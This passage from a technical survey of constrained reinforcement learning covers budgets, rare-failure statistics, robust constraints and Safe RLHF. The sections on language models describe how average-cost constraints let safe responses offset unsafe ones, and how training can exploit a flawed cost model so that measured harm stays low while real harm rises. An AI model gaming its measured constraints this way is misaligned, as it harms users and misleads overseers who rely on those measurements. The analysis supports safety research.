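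With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy of finite cost solves the almost-sure problem exactly. In practice, computation requires a finite penalty n. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity conditions, the lowest expected cost converges to the infinite-penalty value as n grows. But for any given n, the optimal policy may still have a small chance of exceeding the budget, and as with any fixed penalty, making such failures rarer requires a larger n.

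Sootla and colleagues trained policies from five random seeds and tested them on 100 runs. One task was to swing up a pendulum while limiting the time spent near an unsafe angle. The Sauté versions of three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) stayed within the budget of 30 in every test run. Versions that adjust a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it in some runs, as did CPO, which applies a limit on expected cost in each policy update. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability 1, but the tests cannot show that, because a policy that exceeds its budget in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of staying within it in all 100.

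On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, the multiplier method and CPO met the limit only on average. They favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so their costs varied widely. The Sauté policies performed best overall. Removing parts of the method showed what each part did:

- Without the penalty, the policies behaved much like ones trained with no constraint.
- Without the budget as an input, they became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. On the single pendulum this mattered less, because all runs started near the same position and used the budget at a similar rate.
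- Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues blame numerical problems in training, since ordinary costs were between 0 and 1.

The last result is a problem for rare failures, because they need exactly the large penalties that made training less reliable.

Because the policy takes the budget as an input, the operator can change the budget after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although some runs exceeded the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept costs within the limit more reliably.

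The hardest tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the learner receives 46 or 56 measurements. A few runs of the Sauté policies exceeded the budget, and in a few others the robot stayed safe but did badly at the task. The multiplier method and CPO did better at the task on average but regularly exceeded the budget. Limiting CVaR for the worst 1% of runs was somewhat competitive in Safety Gym but failed on a robot-arm task.

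The theorem does not carry over to the trained network, because it describes the optimal policy and neither training nor testing shows that the network has found that policy. Sootla and colleagues also do not solve the problem of violations during training, and McMahan and Zhu list learning without any violations as an open problem.

The record of the budget remains exact as long as the controller measures every cost correctly. A designer can therefore restore the guarantee as Chatterjee and colleagues did for their planner, by letting the network choose only actions whose k, in the notation of Castellano and colleagues, is no greater than the remaining budget. This requires computing k from a reliable list of transitions or replacing it with safe overestimates. For a robot with continuous measurements, finding overestimates that still leave it enough freedom to do its task may be as hard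 as the original problem.

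## Rare catastrophes when the probabilities are unknown

A controller that tracks its remaining budget needs a complete list of possible transitions, and a controller with a bound on expected cost also needs their probabilities. An agent that learns from experience starts with neither. Its estimates for common events soon become accurate, but it may never collect enough data about a rare catastrophe.

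### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system completes n independent trials under the same conditions without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.3%. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million such trials. If each shift counts as one trial, a machine that runs three shifts a day would need more than 2,700 years.

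The system also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

A bound on expected cost multiplies this uncertainty by the size of the loss. If a catastrophe costs K, then after n clean trials its contribution to the expected cost per trial could be as high as 3K/n. Suppose ordinary breakdowns cost 1 per fast shift and a slow shift costs 3, but a fast shift also has an unknown probability of destroying the factory, at a cost of 1 million. The operator can show that running fast is cheaper only once 3,000,000/n falls below 2, which takes 1.5 million fast shifts without a disaster. An operator who enters the observed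 frequency of zero into the linear programme will run fast from the start.

The bound of 3/n also applies only to the policy and conditions tested. If an agent picks the best of 100 policies, each with no failures in n trials, the bound that holds for all of them at once rises to about log(100/0.05)/n, or 7.6/n. Trials in a simulator measure the policy's failure rate in the simulator, which may leave out the real cause of a disaster.

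Minimax control needs no probabilities, but it does need a list of possible outcomes. No number of clean trials can prove that an outcome is impossible, because 3/n never reaches zero, so the list has to come from other knowledge, such as the physics of the machine. If the list is wrong, the guarantee can fail without warning. For example, slowing down after a breakdown keeps the two-shift total cost to 13 if a breakdown is the worst that can happen in a shift. If a fast shift can also start a fire that costs 1,000, the same policy can cost 1,000 or more. Listing every imaginable event can make the bound impossible to meet, so the designer has to leave some out, usually by judging them too unlikely to matter.

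### Learning under a limit on risk

Geibel and Wysotzki developed an early method for learning a policy under a stated limit on the probability of catastrophe. It needs no model, only real or simulated experience. With a form of Q-learning, the learner estimates the expected reward V of each action and its risk ρ, the probability of ever entering an error state. It picks the action with the highest value of

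ξV − ρ,

where ξ ≥ 0 is a weight. If the reward and the risk use the same discount factor, this is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for each catastrophe. The learner finds the weight as follows.

1. Set ξ = 0 and learn the policy with the lowest risk. If its risk is above the limit ω, the learner has found no policy that meets the limit.
2. Raise ξ slightly and continue learning from the current estimates.
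3. Repeat until the risk exceeds ω, then keep the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit.

The penalty starts infinite and decreases, so the search approaches the limit from the safe side. As with Heger's Q̂-learning, the learner has to experience failures, so in practice it needs a simulator.

The method, which Geibel and Wysotzki call a heuristic, considers only deterministic stationary policies. For the two-shift machine with a limit of 0.15 expected breakdowns, it would return "always slow", because the next policy it could find, "always fast", exceeds the limit. The expected loss of "always slow" is four times that of the fair-coin plan.

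They first tested the method on a grid of 36 cells with 11 error cells along two edges. One of the two goals was close to the error cells. Each move went astray with probability 0.21, and the limit on risk was 0.13. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit from all 25 non-error cells and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46 but broke the limit from two cells. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two, which met the limit everywhere.

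The main experiment used a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had 16 steps to keep the outflow close to 0.8 and the tank level between 0.25 and 0.75. The inflow was random, with a high average at first and a low one later. If the outflow stays at 0.8, the level rises from 0.4 to an average of 0.74 after four steps, so there is about a 30% chance that it is already above 0.75. The controller therefore has to raise the outflow above 0.8 early on.

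Geibel and Wysotzki compared their results with those of a mostly analytical method that Li and colleagues published in 2002. The table gives the expected squared deviation from the target outflow, summed over the run.

| Controller | Risk limit of 20% | Risk limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, schedule fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned schedule, fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
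| Learned controller that observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The third controller did best, but it also had more information. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. The learning method applies more widely, because Li and colleagues' method requires linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. In a harder version that also limited the concentrations of two substances, the lowest risk the learner reached was 6.2%.

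Geibel and Wysotzki estimated each policy's risk from 1,000 test runs, which is enough to check a limit of 10% because the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. But even 1,000 runs without a failure would support only the conclusion that the risk is below 0.3%. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee in advance, only an estimate after training.

### A bound that holds under every plausible model

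In a robust constrained MDP, the bound has to hold under every model in an uncertainty set 𝒫 of plausible transition probabilities. In terms of costs, the problem is to

minimise max E_P[R] subject to max E_P[S] ≤ d,

where each maximum is over the models P in 𝒫. Suppose a fast shift breaks the machine with probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and the manager allows 0.15 expected breakdowns. The operator has to plan for 0.2, which allows only 0.75 fast shifts on average. The expected loss is 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, compared with 1.5 when the probability is known to be 0.1.

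This example is easy because the same model is always the worst one. In general, one model may be worst for the objective and another for the constraint, in which case the Lagrangian method can fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves this with a two-state example. No policy can meet the requirement in the paper's version, but the example still works with a lower one.

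Suppose a robot loses a unit of output for each step it spends in an inspection bay, and must spend at least 0.1 discounted steps there on average, with a discount factor of 0.5. While working, the robot can request an inspection, which takes it to the bay with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. It returns to work one step later. The inspection requirement is hardest to meet when the probability is 0.25, but the loss of output is greatest when it is 0.75.

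| Policy | Steps in the bay if the probability is 0.25 | Steps in the bay if it is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Request with probability 0.42 at each step at work | 0.100 | 0.273 |
| Draw once: always request (probability 0.45) or never request | 0.100 | 0.245 |

With known probabilities, a stationary policy can match the expected totals from drawing a policy at random once at the start. Here the stationary policy matches the draw under one model but not under the other. The dual value is 0.245, which is the cost of the draw, and no stationary policy that meets the requirement achieves it. The duality gap is about 0.027, although the requirement has plenty of slack. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the gap by using a different class of randomised policies.

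Uncertainty can also make memory useful. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example in which an agent first receives one unit of either reward or safety credit, by chance, and then chooses one more unit of either kind. Suppose the chance of receiving credit first is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the expected credit must be at least 1 for every value in that range. An agent with memory chooses whichever kind it lacks, so it always ends up with one of each. An agent without memory has to choose credit with probability 0.6, in case the chance of receiving credit first is only 0.4. If that chance is instead 0.6, the agent's expected reward is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which is the most it can guarantee. If the chance were known to be 0.5, both agents could expect a reward of 1.

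### Methods for robust constraints

The 2025 paper with the two-state example presents RRPO, a method that doesn't use multipliers. In every round, RRPO computes the worst-case value of the objective and of each constraint. If the policy breaks a constraint, the next update improves that constraint. Otherwise the update improves the objective, and RRPO keeps a record of the best policy that has met all the constraints within a small tolerance. In a grid world, RRPO learned a longer route that stayed safe when the ground was slippery, while a similar method without the worst-case values learned the shortest route. The error bound in the guarantee has one part that shrinks with training and another that remains, proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. The second part was added after a public review found a mistake in the proof.

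Ganguly and Ghosh add the remaining budget to the state and work backwards, solving a small linear programme for each pair of state and budget. For S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that about SAH⁵/ε² samples are enough to come within ε of the optimum and exceed the bound by at most ε. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 320 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. In two simulated test problems, the method learned faster than two earlier methods and always or usually met the constraint.

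The optimality claim depends on Ganguly and Ghosh's assumption that the best policy also solves the problem that remains at each later step, once the controller has subtracted what it has accumulated so far. The rover in the cave is a counterexample even with known probabilities, because applying the limit again after a "rocky" reading rules out the rover's best initial plan. The method therefore seems to solve a stricter problem, and its policy may earn less than the optimal one.

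Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the largest single cost in a run instead of the total. They prove that this can create a duality gap even when the model is known. Their remedy is to choose a large number K and minimise the larger of two quantities:

- the worst-case expected total of the main cost, divided by K
- the amount by which the worst-case peak cost exceeds its bound.

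Suppose each main cost is between 0 and 1, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − β). For the best policy that meets the bound, the larger quantity is at most 1/((1 − β)K). The minimiser's larger quantity is no greater, so its main cost is no higher than that policy's and its excess is at most 1/((1 − β)K). With β = 0.9 and K = 1,000, the excess is at most 0.01.

However, the method's peak cost is an average over possible next states, so it equals the true peak only if there is no randomness. In a finite-horizon version without discounting, a one in a thousand chance of a cost of 100 at the next step counts as only 0.1. The method therefore protects against a wrong model more reliably than against a rare disaster.

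The choice of uncertainty set matters just as much. Ganguly and Ghosh consider all models within a certain distance of the estimated one, for three measures of distance. Under two of them, Kullback–Leibler divergence and chi-squared distance, a model is infinitely far away if it gives positive probability to an outcome whose estimated probability is zero. So if the learner has never seen a catastrophe, every model in the set gives it probability zero. For Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of samples in their guarantee grows as 1/ζ², where ζ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, so this factor is a trillion when ζ is one in a million.

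The third measure, total variation distance, does allow unseen outcomes, but it can be too pessimistic. With a radius of 0.01, any action might lead to the worst state with probability 0.01. Over 20 steps, the worst-case risk is at least 18% under every policy, so no policy can meet a limit below 18%. A designer could instead allow each unseen catastrophe a probability of up to 3/n, but this requires a list of catastrophes and millions of trials.

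### Limits on harm in language models

Researchers also use constrained MDPs to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. Each new token, a word or part of a word, is an action in the MDP. *Safe RLHF* (2023) added a separate cost model for harm and trained the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping harm within a limit.

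*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from human judgements of which of two responses is safer and whether each one is safe. Its scores are meant to be positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. The original aim was to limit the cost of every response to every prompt. Because this was hard to guarantee, *Safe RLHF* instead set a limit d on the expected cost. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier along with the language model, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that a further term keeps the model close to its original version.

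Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting weakness "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, even though the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

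Their alternative replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that very safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if every response that can occur is safe. During training, safe responses affect the update only through their helpfulness, while unsafe ones also receive a penalty. With the same starting model, this change reduced the number of unsafe responses.

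The new constraint has no slack, because an average of non-negative numbers cannot be below zero. Slater's condition therefore fails, and there may be no finite multiplier that enforces the limit exactly. Language models usually give every possible response some probability, so it is rarely possible to rule out harmful ones completely. Peng and colleagues aim for safety on "nearly all" prompts, and say that finding a model that is safe on every response may be impossible.

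*Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes a statistical guarantee that the constraint holds with high probability. This guarantee is useful when the constraint limits average harm, but any such guarantee for very rare failures needs about as many tests as the 3/n rule implies.

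### Budgets for ships and software agents

Trial and error is unacceptable for some tasks, so the agent has to learn from existing records. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use the example of ships in the crowded Singapore Strait, where records of positions, speeds and headings are plentiful. Their method first estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. It then allows only actions for which this cost is within the current budget, and learns to maximise reward among them. The cost estimates don't depend on the policy, so the method needs no multiplier, and the operator can change the budget after training.

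Without randomness, the controller can subtract each cost from the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar point out that this fails when outcomes are random, as it did for the machine with a limit of 0.15 expected breakdowns, so they track a different quantity. They report that their method remained safe and matched or outperformed earlier ones on standard tests and the shipping task. But if a ship's records contain no collisions, the estimated cost of a dangerous manoeuvre can be too low.

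For language-model agents, the budget often limits computation rather than harm. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks by writing code over several turns. Each task had a budget for tokens, calls to other software or steps, and the agent's input at every turn included the total and remaining budget. Other agents had a limited number of turns in a simple grid world.

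Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives. Penalising overspending clearly increased the number of tasks completed within budget, compared with untrained models and with models rewarded only for success. The improvement extended to budgets that had not appeared in training. No objective was best on every measure:

- A penalty that rose smoothly once the agent exceeded its budget most often gave the highest success rate within a given budget.
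- A fixed reward of −1 for any overspending generally made agents most likely to stay within budget of their own accord.
- A combination of a learned price for overspending and a penalty for its size came closest to the best success rate on average.

Each budget has its own learned penalty. If a single constraint covered all budgets, an agent could exceed tight budgets and make up for it by staying well under generous ones, much as safe responses offset unsafe ones in *Safe RLHF*. The penalties still don't guarantee compliance. For a token budget this hardly matters, because a separate program can count the tokens and stop the agent at the limit. Harm is much harder to limit this way, because a program may not recognise it until after the action, if at all.

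### Whether the cost measures the right thing

A common objection is that these methods leave the hardest work to the designer, who has to write the cost function and list the catastrophes. If either is wrong, a policy can meet its bound and still cause a disaster. The rating guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that handle images, shows how difficult this is. It gives a simple refusal a score of 0 for harmlessness and reserves scores of 2 and 3 for detailed explanations that reduce harm. A bare refusal to help with a crime does no harm, though there are reasons to prefer a thoughtful answer. The score therefore partly measures helpfulness, which the separate cost model was supposed to leave out.

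Optimisation makes such errors worse. Suppose the cost model wrongly scores one kind of harmful response as safe, and users find those responses helpful. Training will then favour them, because they increase the reward without adding to the measured cost. The measured cost can stay within the limit d while the actual harm rises.

The usual reply is the accountability argument from Ramirez and colleagues that outsiders can check a stated limit. Peng and colleagues support this argument with a model whose average cost met the limit. Because the limit and the cost were separate from the reward, they could show that nearly half of the model's responses were still unsafe by its own cost model.

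This reply is stronger when the cost can be measured independently of the controller. An inspector can check the limits on the tank with a separate level gauge. Testing a language model with the same cost model that guided its training would miss the same kinds of harm, so the test needs new human judgements, preferably from people looking for failures the designers did not list. Even if a thousand test responses were all safe, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as three in a thousand.
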